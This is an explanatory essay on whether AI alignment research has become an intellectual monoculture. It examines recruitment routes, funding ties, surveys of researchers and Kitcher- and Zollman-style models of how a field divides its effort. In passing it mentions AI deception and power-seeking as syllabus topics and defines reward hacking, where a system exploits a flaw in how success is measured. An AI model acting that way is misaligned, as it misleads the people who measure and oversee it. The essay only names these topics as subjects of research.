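# The risks of intellectual monoculture in AI alignment research

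## What is an intellectual monoculture in research?

AI alignment research is the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals that their makers and users intend. It is part of the wider field of AI safety. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) also includes in that field testing models for dangerous capabilities, keeping models reliable when someone tampers with their inputs, and, increasingly, proposals for governing AI. Many of the people who started alignment research, and many who funded it, came from two overlapping communities, effective altruism and the rationalists. Critics, some of them inside the field, worry that this common origin has produced an intellectual monoculture, a research community whose members share so many assumptions or methods that they tend to miss the same things.

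One student's path illustrates the worry. *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (Anchorage Daily News, 2023) reports that Gabriel Mukobi, a Stanford undergraduate who cared about animal welfare, found it hard to believe when he first heard that AI might wipe out humanity. He joined Stanford's effective altruism club, and as AI advanced, the warnings came to look prescient. In 2022 he announced a student group, Stanford AI Alignment, which would recruit broadly and then "funnel" the most promising students onward. Because some people thought the field disreputable, he wrote that the group would "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors".

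Students who entered this way joined reading groups that gave them free books and covered recent alignment papers. They posted career advice on the Effective Altruism Forum. Those who led campus groups could receive up to $80,000 a year through a fellowship from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with strong ties to effective altruism. A student could learn about alignment, debate it and earn a living from it within one circle of people.

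Reading groups are still a common way to enter AI safety research. MIT's student group MAIA runs an eight-week one in the autumn of 2026, with about ten fellows and two facilitators per section, and requires no prior background. The summer syllabus, MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), begins with machine learning and forecasts of AI progress, then covers deception and power-seeking by AI systems, and ends with careers in AI safety. It also includes tort law and export controls. A syllabus is weak evidence of narrowness, since every discipline has one and students do not believe everything on it.

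### The communities and their outlook

A worldview is a set of background beliefs and values that shapes which questions seem important and which answers seem plausible. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and argument to look for the ways to do the most good. It first became known for causes such as malaria nets and later became an early funder of AI safety. The rationalist community is the network that grew around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, where people discussed much of the early alignment work. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces modern alignment research to Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing many prominent researchers credit with drawing them into the field. Transformer's main funder is Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), so its criticism comes from inside the same funding circle.

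Longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, has many adherents in both communities. The Anchorage Daily News describes a more extreme version, which puts people who might live millions of years from now ahead of present suffering, but the definition above doesn't require this. Alignment research doesn't require longtermism either, since a person who expects dangerous AI within a decade already has enough reason to work on it.

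Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy study these overlapping groups as a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing and judging knowledge. Their abstract describes a culture that fuses moral convictions with knowledge claims. If they are right, it is harder to tell whether the community is a monoculture, because people's values and their ways of weighing evidence can vary separately.

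### Sameness of people and sameness of method

The word "monoculture" comes from farming. Planting a single crop across a field is more efficient, but one pest or disease can then destroy the whole crop. Messeri and Crockett (2024) apply the term to science in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*. They write about scientists' growing reliance on AI tools, so applying it to alignment researchers extends their argument beyond its original subject. The extension seems fair, because they define a monoculture by what a community prioritizes, and AI tools are only one possible cause.

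An intellectual monoculture in research can take two forms. A monoculture of knowers arises when a community prioritizes one standpoint, along with its values and assumptions. A standpoint is the perspective people have because of their social position, training or experience, and it influences which questions they ask and how they interpret evidence. A monoculture of knowing arises when a community prioritizes one way of asking questions and of deciding when it understands something well enough. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) restates the first as sameness in the standpoints from which people do science and the second as sameness in how they do it.

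Either form of monoculture can occur without the other. Messeri and Crockett note that when online studies became popular in social science, researchers came to rely more on questionnaires in which people describe themselves and less on measures of what people do. Questionnaires are easy to put online whatever a researcher's background, so a mixed group of knowers can drift into one way of knowing. Conversely, graduates of one campus club might join research programmes with little in common, such as studying the internal workings of models, building contests in which AI systems argue before a human judge, or drafting liability law.

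There is some evidence that alignment researchers hold varied views. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on 17 interviews with AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, found the field more divided on important questions than an outsider might expect. The interviewer asked people to give their own views and avoid deferring to others, which probably brought out more disagreement than they show when choosing projects or applying for grants. The sample is also small. Still, the interviews are a reason not to assume that researchers who share a social world also share the same hypotheses.

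Both forms are hard to see from within. Messeri and Crockett use "illusion of exploratory breadth" for the mistaken belief that one is exploring all testable hypotheses when one's tools reach only some of them. The matching mistake for knowers has a long history. When nearly all scientists came from similar backgrounds, they didn't recognize that they shared a standpoint, and the sameness became visible only after other people joined. Messeri and Crockett told Scientific American that many kinds of minds working on a problem are more likely to spot false assumptions and missed opportunities.

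People who complain about monoculture often conflate demographic sameness, shared values and shared hypotheses. Demographic sameness means that researchers are similar in age, sex, class, nationality and so on. Values are what they want to bring about, and hypotheses are what they think is true, for instance that a sufficiently capable AI system will tend to seek power. A shared hypothesis can mislead everyone at once if it is false. Demography and values matter less directly, by influencing which questions people pick and which answers they find believable.

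People's backgrounds and their views are only loosely connected, as two colleagues at Stanford show. Paul Edwards and Steve Luby taught a class on human extinction together. According to the Anchorage Daily News, Luby seemed to find the arguments about AI persuasive and reordered his lessons to emphasize the imminent risks, while Edwards still ranked climate change as the bigger threat. Luby added that nobody had to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to be concerned, and he had reached much the same hypothesis as the effective altruists without adopting the rest of their outlook. Demography is still relevant, since Messeri and Crockett cite research in which scientists' choice of topic correlates with their race and gender. Counting researchers by demographic group can suggest where questions may be missing, but someone still has to work out what those questions are.

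How uniform a field looks also depends on how one defines it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that AI safety should include every project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on bias, privacy and misinformation, which safety researchers often treat as marginal. They point out that the field's boundaries affect what researchers read, whom they work with and who counts as an expert. Defined this broadly, the field contains a good deal of dissent about catastrophic risk. A definition that admits only people who study catastrophic risk excludes most of the dissenters, so agreement among those who remain is weak evidence, both for critics who report it and for insiders who cite it in support of their views.

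### Lock-in, earned agreement and Kuhn's "essential tension"

The problem with an intellectual monoculture is lock-in, a field's continued commitment to one hypothesis or method after the evidence would justify spreading effort more widely. Lock-in often begins with premature convergence, when researchers settle on an answer before they have tested the alternatives enough. Agreement alone does not make a field a monoculture; chemists agree that water contains hydrogen and oxygen, for example. A locked-in field can look the same to an outsider as one that has found the truth, but in the second, researchers have seriously tested the alternatives and would still change their minds if contrary evidence appeared.

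Lock-in can happen even when researchers are open-minded and act in good faith. Fazelpour and colleagues represent a research strategy as a list of N yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a team developing a drug adopts a particular assumption about the data. K is the number of other decisions that affect the value of each one. When K is zero, a team can find the better option for each decision separately and combine the results. As K rises, the value of each choice depends on more of the others, and small improvements can lead away from the best strategy.

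Suppose a research strategy depends on two linked decisions. The current strategy scores 0.6, changing either decision alone lowers the score to 0.4, and changing both raises it to 1. A team that tries one change at a time and keeps only improvements will stay at 0.6, which modellers call a local optimum, even if it reads its evidence correctly at every step. If every team in the field starts from the same strategy and searches in the same way, they will all get stuck there. This is why, in some models, a field does better with transient diversity, which is variety that lasts until someone finds the better answer and then fades into agreement.

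Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, thought that a field could have too much dissent. His 1959 essay "The Essential Tension" describes the pull between the wish for innovation and the conservatism that most scientists need in their daily work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he argued that in ordinary periods, which he called normal science, researchers solve puzzles inside a framework of common theories, values, instruments and techniques. They make progress only if they are strongly committed to that framework, and scientific training deliberately instils the commitment. Where rival schools dispute the fundamentals, they put much of their energy into the dispute and little into building on anyone's results.

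Kuhn acknowledged that commitment has drawbacks. During normal science, researchers do not test the theories that guide them, and they ignore or explain away awkward results where they can. Karl Popper, who opposed Kuhn on this point, held that one reproducible anomaly should be enough to refute a theory. Kuhn thought researchers lose confidence in a theory only when especially troublesome anomalies accumulate, and that no rule fixes how many it takes. A field therefore needs enough shared commitment to study problems in depth and enough dissent to change direction, but no formula gives the right balance.

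Defenders of a common outlook in alignment research can use the first half of Kuhn's argument. People who accept a framework can get on with their work without reopening the question of whether advanced AI is dangerous every week. But Kuhn also thought that a healthy consensus forms when one school solves problems its rivals share, so impressively that the rivals' followers join it. Agreement that spreads through reading lists and hiring needs a comparable achievement behind it before Kuhn's defence applies in full.

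Kuhn's account may also not fully apply to present-day research. *Essential Tensions in Twenty-First-Century Science* (2024), a chapter on his argument, points out that he assumed individuals working within isolated disciplines, and concludes that the argument need not hold for collaborative and interdisciplinary science. Teams that combine several disciplines may be able to sustain both commitment and dissent, with different members supplying each. Alignment research draws on computer science, philosophy and policy, so this doubt applies to it, though contact between disciplines helps less if the people from each one entered the field by the same route.

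### The claim as a chain of four links

The charge against alignment research is a causal one, and it has four links.

1. Recruitment selects a worldview. *AI safety university groups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends introductory reading groups on the model of EA's own introductory programme, and counts nine universities that ran the same alignment curriculum in one semester. In another post there, *University EA groups need fixing*, an insider worries that members do very little of their own thinking about which causes matter most and defer to EA organisations. Selection and deference would have the same effect: newcomers end up with the outlook of the people who invited them.

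2. The worldview limits the hypotheses people propose. Suppose that newcomers learn to picture an advanced AI as a rational agent with a goal, an assumption that Transformer lists among the unsubstantiated claims once current on LessWrong. They will readily think of hidden goals and deception. They may be slower to think of dangers that involve no such agent. This link needs evidence of its own, and the disagreements in *Big Picture AI Safety* count against a strong version of it.

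3. Funding and review keep the limits in place. Authors who want to join the AI Alignment Forum, a selective offshoot of LessWrong, must first win "significant trust" from existing members, Transformer reports, and a job in alignment is not sufficient. Edwards told the Anchorage Daily News that online forums work like a form of peer review, with authors revising in response to comments, but bypass vetting by outside experts. Conventional review has its own failings, among them long delays and reviewers who hand the job to ChatGPT, and the forums offer quick and detailed criticism. The objection is that the critics may share the author's assumptions.

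4. Researchers miss something true or useful as a result. Specialists in language processing complain, according to Transformer, that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to work out what computations a model performs inside) "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. That is a real cost, but a modest one. An important hypothesis that nobody tested, because nobody in the community would have thought of it, would be far more serious.

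The full charge requires all four links to hold. If each link had a 70 per cent chance of holding, assuming that the earlier ones held, the whole chain would have a chance of about 24 per cent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why proving one link is not enough to prove the rest. For example, a survey showing that most alignment researchers are effective altruists would support the claim about recruitment but not the claim about missed hypotheses.

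Even if researchers' philosophy did not narrow their work, other pressures could. A former OpenAI employee told the publication Transformer that the company's review of papers, which mostly concerned how findings would look, affected which projects people were willing to start. Such pressure could produce a monoculture of knowing even among researchers who had never heard of effective altruism.

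## How do people enter alignment research, and what do they share?

For roughly its first fifteen years, alignment research had few jobs and little standing in universities. People came to it by reading about it, then meeting others who had read the same things. Student groups, fellowships and company teams came later. Each route attracts some people and puts others off, so the field can develop a shared outlook without anyone planning it.

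### The routes in

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) about 25 years ago, drew people into the field with his essays and his long fan-fiction novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. Anyone could read them, but the readers who stayed were presumably those who enjoyed long abstract arguments and could follow them without a teacher. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe". That reputation gave young computer scientists who wanted conventional careers good reason to stay away, so the early field probably had a disproportionate number of people who trusted an unusual argument over the judgement of established experts.

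Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the subject some academic backing. In 2003 Bostrom published a thought experiment about an AI that is told to make paperclips and destroys everything else to make more. His book *Superintelligence* followed in 2014. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) calls a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico a landmark, and dates Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI to August 2016. Also in 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* listed five technical problems, including reward hacking, in which a system scores well by exploiting a flaw in how its makers measure success. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits that paper with turning the philosophers' concerns into a research agenda.

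The five problems gave people another way into the field, because a student could work on reward hacking in an ordinary machine-learning lab without accepting any argument about extinction. University labs select students for grades and mathematical ability, and students also need the luck to find a willing supervisor. Progress there was slow, and *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) still described a "nascent research community" that had workshops at larger AI conferences but no conference of its own.

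Student groups offered company as well as arguments. Asya, who makes grants on the capacity-building team at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), collected eight career stories. In one, Adam joined a reading group run by Harvard's AI safety club and made most of his close friends there. At a retreat he met Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a non-profit, then did a fellowship at Redwood and stayed on to work there. A group like this selects for students whose university has one, who have free evenings, and who get on with the existing members. Asya chose people whose work the funder admires, so the stories show how this route can succeed but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

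Some recruits start as teenagers. In 2022 the Atlas Fellowship chose 100 people aged 13 to 19 from more than 4,000 applicants and offered scholarships of up to $50,000, as 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* reports. Fellows spent 12 days in Berkeley, where alignment researchers lectured. One fellow, Evan Osgood, left convinced that alignment was a serious problem and now does safety research at the University of Pennsylvania. Samuel Ratnam attended both Atlas and a similar programme, Non-Trivial, which he later helped run. He said Non-Trivial's worksheets feel as if they "indoctrinate you into an ideology".

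Others leave. Crystal Lin stepped down as co-president of the effective altruism club at the University of Toronto because, she told the magazine, "I didn't enjoy how instrumental I felt". A student whom the magazine calls Alice cut back her contact with the movement after an Atlas instructor argued to her that biology might explain why men did better in effective altruism circles. Departures like these make a community more uniform even if its recruiters welcome everyone, and a survey of those who stayed won't include the people who left.

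The careers organisation 80,000 Hours reaches people who may never have joined a club. It ranks problems by importance, tractability (how much an extra person could achieve) and neglectedness (how few people already work on them). For years the ranking favoured AI safety, partly because few people worked on it. The method appeals to people willing to choose a career by comparing causes, and is less useful to someone who loves a particular subject or wants to help a particular place.

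Fellowships then teach interested people the skills they need to get hired. MATS pairs early-career researchers with mentors, and ARENA trains them in the engineering that alignment experiments require. Both select for technical ability and for people who can put other commitments aside. Mentors also tend to prefer people who suit their own projects, so fellows can pick up a research taste along with the skills. Company teams put engineering first, and they need people who are comfortable working for a firm whose products they worry about. They pay far better than universities. According to Transformer, the average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI.

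People who come through these routes often end up running them. Ryan, another of Asya's examples, read LessWrong at school and helped organise an effective altruism group in Queensland during his physics doctorate. He took part in the MATS pilot, sent its organisers a document on how to improve the programme, and has co-led it since late 2022. A newcomer from outside could do the same, but the people who choose the next intake will most easily recognise promise in applicants who resemble them. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently vetted applicants for his own team, told Transformer that vetting is "just so much easier" with someone he already knows.

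### Ahmed and colleagues on the "epistemic community"

The fullest outside account of these routes is a Princeton study of the AI safety "epistemic community" by Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) examines how the community develops and maintains itself through its social, intellectual and organisational practices. For a 2025 talk at UC Santa Cruz, Ahmed asked more broadly how artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, went from a niche thought experiment to something policymakers treat as inevitable.

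*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls the study an ethnography, a close description of a community based on observing it. The research began in 2022. Ahmed told Hendrix in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024) that the team wanted to see how a sudden infusion of money would affect an already close-knit community. The money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire whose company FTX collapsed that November. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, she said the team started with the grants made by his FTX Future Fund and also studied 80,000 Hours early on.

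The team analysed four sites, which Princeton CITP lists as online community-building, AI forecasting, AI safety research and prize competitions. Community-building covers web forums and career advice, through which newcomers learn the vocabulary and find jobs. Forecasters put dates and probabilities on advances in AI and on disasters, which gives members a shared sense of urgency. Researchers post papers on the forums, often without peer review, and others build on them within days. In a prize competition, a sponsor sets a question and pays for the answers its judges like best.

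Ahmed and colleagues argue that these activities reinforce one another. For example, a forecast that AGI is near might make alignment look urgent, leading a student to follow the career advice and take up a forum's open problem. If her solution wins a prize, that could help her get a job, and she might then advise the next student. Each step can be reasonable and taken in good faith, yet everyone who judges her work may share the assumption behind the original forecast. The study also finds that members rely heavily on trust and reputation, and that they are spread across technology companies, universities and policy organisations, so their ideas spread well beyond the forums.

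An ethnography can show that such a loop exists and how it works, but not how many researchers went through it or how firmly they believe what they heard there. The result also depends on where the research starts. A team that begins with the FTX Future Fund and 80,000 Hours will find effective altruism at the centre, whereas one that began with researchers who publish robustness papers at machine-learning conferences might have described the field differently. Even some of the fund's grantees don't match the first team's description well. Ahmed recalled computer science professors who used the money to buy themselves out of a semester's teaching and thought of it as just another grant.

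The study also doesn't compare alignment with any other field, so it is hard to say whether alignment is unusually closed. Particle physicists, for example, have tight networks and a specialized vocabulary too. The study doesn't test whether the community overlooked any particular hypothesis.

Ahmed is a critic of the movement. She told UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* that the belief that AGI will solve all social problems attracts far more funding than work on the everyday harms of AI. The study appeared in a special issue whose editors say the contributors reviewed each other's papers, so people with similar objections to the field did much of the checking. Critics find the same weakness in the alignment forums. This doesn't make the study's description wrong, and some of what Ahmed reports is evidence that people in the field don't all share the same beliefs. Most of the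 people she interviewed struck her as earnest, and not all identified as effective altruists or longtermists. Several wore the movement's merchandise while telling her they just liked the community.

### What the surveys show

The field is small. The EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis* estimates that it had about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, with 600 in technical roles, growing by 21 per cent a year, and 500 in policy and other roles, growing by 30 per cent. Such counts depend heavily on who qualifies. At Atlas in 2022, Osgood learned that there were around 100 AI safety researchers in the world. Annual growth of 21 per cent would imply about 340 technical workers in 2022, so either growth was faster or the two counts used different definitions.

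The best figures on how people entered the field come from a 2023 survey, described by Asya, in which Coefficient Giving asked 329 people to name, without prompting, the four most important influences on their careers.

| Influence | Share naming it | People |
|---|---|---|
| A university group | 25% | 82 |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% | 66 |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% | 38 |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 11% | 37 |
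| William MacAskill's writing | 5% | 17 |
| LessWrong | 4% | 12 |
| Bostrom's writing | 4% | 12 |
| MATS | 2% | 6 |

Sixty per cent of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that Asya's team was funding. Several features of the survey push that number up. The funder chose whom to ask and ran the survey partly to evaluate its own grants. The respondents worked on global catastrophic risks in general, or seemed likely to, so the sample includes policy staff and people who run recruitment programmes. The question was also about influence rather than first contact, so a person who first heard of alignment from a newspaper might still credit a university group with their career. MATS ranks low at least partly because it was new in 2023.

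The closest thing to a census of alignment researchers' beliefs and demographics is a survey by AE Studio, a company that also does alignment research. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports answers from about 125 alignment researchers. Most were under 30. It gives the share of men as 84 per cent and also as nine men to every woman, which are consistent only if about 7 per cent of respondents gave some other answer. About 55 per cent called themselves progressive to some extent, and four people called themselves conservative. The group scored high on compassion and low on respect for tradition in a test of moral values, but its scores for liberty were spread much as one would expect in any population.

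Nearly all of these respondents came from a post on LessWrong, and AE Studio rewarded each with a $40 donation to an AI safety organisation. The survey therefore probably undercounts university researchers and company engineers who have nothing to do with the forum, and without them it can't show how uniform the field is. Most respondents were seriously involved in the work, though. Berg put the share receiving funding for it at about 80 per cent, and about 75 per cent had done it for more than a year.

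The survey also asked respondents to guess their colleagues' views. They guessed well about which research directions were popular but misjudged when their colleagues expected AGI. Most did not expect it within five years but believed that the community did. Researchers who overestimate how much their colleagues agree with one another may keep their doubts to themselves, which would make the community look more uniform than it is.

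There is less evidence about researchers' academic disciplines. Ahmed told Overthink that the people her team studied came mostly from computer science, engineering, statistics and mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics. They had often read the same few books, including *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. More than 55 per cent of AE Studio's respondents agreed that alignment should draw on more disciplines than it does.

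There are better figures for effective altruists, but they are a different population from alignment researchers. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) summarises a 2019 survey in which members were mostly male, white, non-religious, on the left or centre-left and aged 25 to 34. More than 90 per cent had a degree, and 20 per cent had attended one of the world's top 20 universities. They closely resemble AE Studio's sample, as we would expect if the movement supplied many of the field's recruits.

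Even committed effective altruists don't all hold the views that critics attribute to them. AE Studio ran a parallel survey of the movement, and *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes respondents as lukewarm about longtermism. This rests mainly on their responses to two statements, one welcoming the movement's shift towards longtermist causes and the other saying that these causes should be its main focus. Across these surveys, respondents look more alike in age, sex and general politics than in moral philosophy.

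### Who pays, and who knows whom

Transformer notes that effective altruists make up a small part of global health charity but dominate AI safety, partly because they entered the field first. American federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, so non-profits turned to donors who already worried about advanced AI. The largest of these donors, Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205m since January 2024 to groups "navigating transformative AI", according to Transformer, which is one of its grantees.

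The foundation renamed itself in November 2025, shortly before Transformer's article, so the $205m covers a little under two years, or about $107m a year. The EA Crux Project estimates all philanthropic funding for the field in 2024 at $110m to $130m. By those figures, one foundation supplied more than four fifths of the donated money. But the two totals may not cover the same grants, and Asya writes that the capacity-building team alone gave away more than $150m in 2025. Either the foundation's giving rose steeply or the $205m leaves out much of it. The foundation is still clearly the dominant donor, and an applicant it turns down has few funders of similar size to try.

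Personal ties are just as dense. Transformer's main example is METR, a non-profit that tests the most advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. Its founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies. It has also hired people from 80,000 Hours and from two funders, Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI. By the time of the article, Christiano was head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving.

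People with ties to METR have worked for the companies whose models it tests, for the main funder of the field and for a government body that sets standards. In a field of about a thousand people, some of this is unavoidable, since an evaluator needs staff who understand the models and most such people have worked at the companies. Transformer's sources generally thought people handled these conflicts of interest in good faith. For monoculture, however, independence matters more than good faith. If METR, a company and a funder all reach the same conclusion, an outsider may count three separate judgements even though the people behind them learned from each other.

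Much of the field also works in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where funders and researchers often share offices and sometimes homes. Ahmed told Hendrix that she and her colleagues had seen forum posts advising people to play down a project's connection to effective altruism. If people follow this advice, outsiders will find it harder to spot shared origins.

### How far the routes have widened

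The biggest change in funding has come from governments. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a dataset of 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, finds that public funding overtook philanthropy around 2023. It lists $159m for Britain's AI Security Institute, $74m from the British research agency ARIA and $36.5m from Canada, with smaller sums from the United States and Australia. Part of this money pays for the governments' own institutes and is not open to outside applicants, but researchers at those institutes answer to ministries, whose priorities differ from those of foundations.

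The mix of participants has also shifted. In the dataset, researchers account for 56 per cent of events before 2014 and 29 per cent from 2024 onwards. Companies account for 26 per cent of the recent events and governments for 24 per cent, up from nothing. These percentages are rough, because the early figure rests on only nine events and the compiler searched recent years much more thoroughly. New organisations have also multiplied, with 24 founded in 2024 alone, many of them small specialist firms. Venture investors, who expect a return, have put about $268m into safety start-ups.

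Interest in AI safety has grown at universities. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of models at Harvard, called it a "super, super hot topic" among computer science students. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) says the field has broadened in response to its critics and now includes technical work on governance and the methods engineers use to keep whole systems safe.

Applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now almost as low as Harvard's. With so many applicants, the selectors could choose a much more varied group than before, or one that fits their preferences more closely. Many of the newer routes into the field also share a funder. Asya lists MATS, the online course provider BlueDot, the Berkeley research centre Constellation, 80,000 Hours and a number of university groups among the team's grantees. People in government jobs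 may have come through the same routes, since 80,000 Hours advertises posts in the British government alongside those at AI companies.

Some students still enter the field through university effective altruism clubs. Hazem Hassan recently revived Penn's club, whose previous organisers had all graduated or taken leave to work on AI safety. When he asked for advice on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reply praised the club as a "force multiplier" for producing "value-aligned" young people. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued in 2026 that the movement still needs a broader base.

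Coefficient Giving's survey may be out of date as a description of the field. If the technical workforce grew by 21 per cent a year from 2023 to 2026, passing through 600 in 2025, it went from about 410 people to about 725, and at least 44 per cent of today's researchers arrived after the survey. Suppose that 60 per cent of the 2023 workforce owed a good part of their careers to a programme that one team at one foundation paid for, as the survey found, and that nobody has left since. If the same is true of 60 per cent of the newcomers, the share for the whole field is still 60 per cent. If it is true of none of them, the share is about 34 per cent.

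The 60 per cent is probably too high for alignment researchers as a whole, because the funder picked the sample. It also leaves out people who were drawn in by Yudkowsky's essays without the help of a funded programme. A fair guess is that the old route shaped the careers of between a third and a half of the people now doing technical alignment work, with a higher share in non-profits and fellowships and a lower one in companies and government. It did not necessarily shape their views. Crystal Lin, for example, followed that route far enough to run a club but did not come to share its aims.

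## When does a uniform community search worse than a varied one?

Whether a shared route into alignment harms the research depends partly on the problem researchers are trying to solve. On an easy problem, a like-minded group can do as well as a varied one and may finish sooner. Philosophers and economists have built mathematical models to find out when variety matters. In most of these models, the researchers are honest and reason well, so any failure comes from how the group divides its effort or shares its results.

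### Dividing people between two approaches

Philip Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who can look for a molecule's structure either by X-ray crystallography or by guessing and building models. Everyone agrees that crystallography gives an individual chemist the better chance, so every chemist chooses it. They never find the structure, because only guesswork would have worked. The community would have done better if some of them had built models, even though they all thought that method less likely to succeed.

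Suppose that 100 researchers face two rival approaches, A and B, of which at most one is right. With n people working on it, A succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − e^(−n/20)) and B with probability 0.3(1 − e^(−n/20)). The formula is one of Kitcher's, but the numbers are invented. The 0.6 and 0.3 are the chances of success with unlimited staff. The part in brackets is the fraction of that chance that n people reach, which is about 63 per cent for 20 people and 86 per cent for 40, so each new recruit adds less than the one before.

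Since A and B cannot both be right, the community's chance of success is the sum of its chances of succeeding through A and through B. With everyone on A, it is about 0.60. The chance is highest when moving one more person either way no longer helps. This happens at n = 50 + 10 ln(0.6/0.3), or about 57 people on A and 43 on B, which raises the chance to about 0.83. If A is right, moving 43 people to B lowers the chance of success only from 99 to 94 per cent, because A already had more people than it needed to be very likely to succeed. If B is right, the move raises the chance from zero to 88 per cent.

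Now suppose everyone misjudges the two approaches and puts the ceilings at 0.9 for A and 0.05 for B. They think A is eighteen times as promising as B, when it is only twice as promising. If they choose the best split for those figures, about 79 people work on A and 21 on B, and their real chance of success is about 0.78, 5 percentage points below the best possible. If they leave B out, it is 23 points below. Excluding an approach does far more harm than underrating it, because the first people on a neglected approach contribute the most. If everyone worked on A, moving ten people to B would raise the chance from 0.60 to 0.71, about half of the possible gain.

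This comparison favours the mistaken researchers, because it assumes that someone plans the split. Kitcher also considers people who only want to win a prize. Everyone who worked on the successful approach has an equal chance of getting it, so these people have a reason to leave a crowded approach. If they know the true ceilings, they settle at about 72 on A and 28 on B. With the mistaken figures, nobody leaves A, because each of the 100 people there expects a 0.9 per cent chance of the prize, while someone who moved to B alone would expect about 0.2 per cent.

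| How the 100 researchers choose | On A | On B | Real chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each takes the approach that looks best | 100 | 0 | 0.60 |
| A planner knows the true ceilings | 57 | 43 | 0.83 |
| A planner believes the mistaken ceilings | 79 | 21 | 0.78 |
| Prize-seekers know the true ceilings | 72 | 28 | 0.81 |
| Prize-seekers believe the mistaken ceilings | 100 | 0 | 0.60 |

In this example, competition for credit keeps people on B only while they think A is less than about five times as promising. A planner would keep someone on B until A seemed about 140 times as promising. A shared bias toward A that would do little harm in a planned community can therefore leave no one working on B when researchers choose for themselves.

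The case for splitting also depends on the size of the community. Under the same formula, a community of 14 or fewer people should put everyone on A, because even the last person to join A adds more than the first person on B would. A very young field may therefore do best to concentrate on one approach at first and split once it has grown.

Some approaches need a critical mass. Kitcher models these with a second formula, in which early recruits achieve little, progress then speeds up, and finally it levels off. Suppose A and B each need 40 people to reach their ceilings. Any split that gives both at least 40 has a 0.9 chance of success, but a lone researcher on B adds only about a twentieth of a percentage point, so tolerating a single dissenter would make almost no difference. Prize-seekers who start on A will all stay there. Kitcher suggests that a laboratory director who can move a whole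 staff at once may solve this problem, and in the example a team of 14 would gain slightly by switching together.

Urgency can favour concentration too. Kitcher compares the expected values of two ways to assign researchers to rival theories. Putting everyone on the likelier theory is worth (q1 − q2)u1, where q1 and q2 are the chances that each theory is true and u1 is the value of having put everyone on the true one. Working on both is worth p·u2, where p is the chance that the true theory overcomes its current difficulties when enough people work on it, and u2 is the smaller value of settling the question after a split. If the odds are 60 to 40, p is 0.5 and u2 is half of u1, splitting is worth 0.25u1 and concentrating is worth 0.20u1. If delay reduces u2 to 0.3 of u1, the value of splitting falls to 0.15u1 and concentrating is better. Someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years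 could reasonably use this argument for backing the leading approach.

### When shared results mislead everyone

The researchers in Kitcher's model know the odds at the start. Kevin Zollman studied researchers who have to discover the odds by experiment while hearing about one another's results. His 2007 paper, *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, applies a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal to science.

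1. Doctors choose between an old treatment, whose success rate they know, and a new one that is either slightly better or slightly worse.
2. Each doctor begins with a random degree of belief that the new treatment is better, and uses it if that belief is above 0.5.
3. Each sees the results of their own trials and those of the colleagues they are linked to, and updates the belief by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.
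4. They repeat this until all of them have gone back to the old treatment or all are almost certain that the new one is better.

Trials of the old treatment provide no information about the new one, so if everyone gives up on the new treatment, the community never finds out that it made a mistake.

Zollman gives an example with four researchers, who put the chance that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. It is better, but only the last two try it, and both get a disappointing result. Such a result has a 40 per cent chance of occurring if the treatment is better and a 60 per cent chance if it is worse, so the chance that both researchers get one is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. Once all four hear both results, their estimates fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46, and nobody tries the treatment again. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her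 estimate would have fallen to about 0.56. She would have run another trial and might have found the error.

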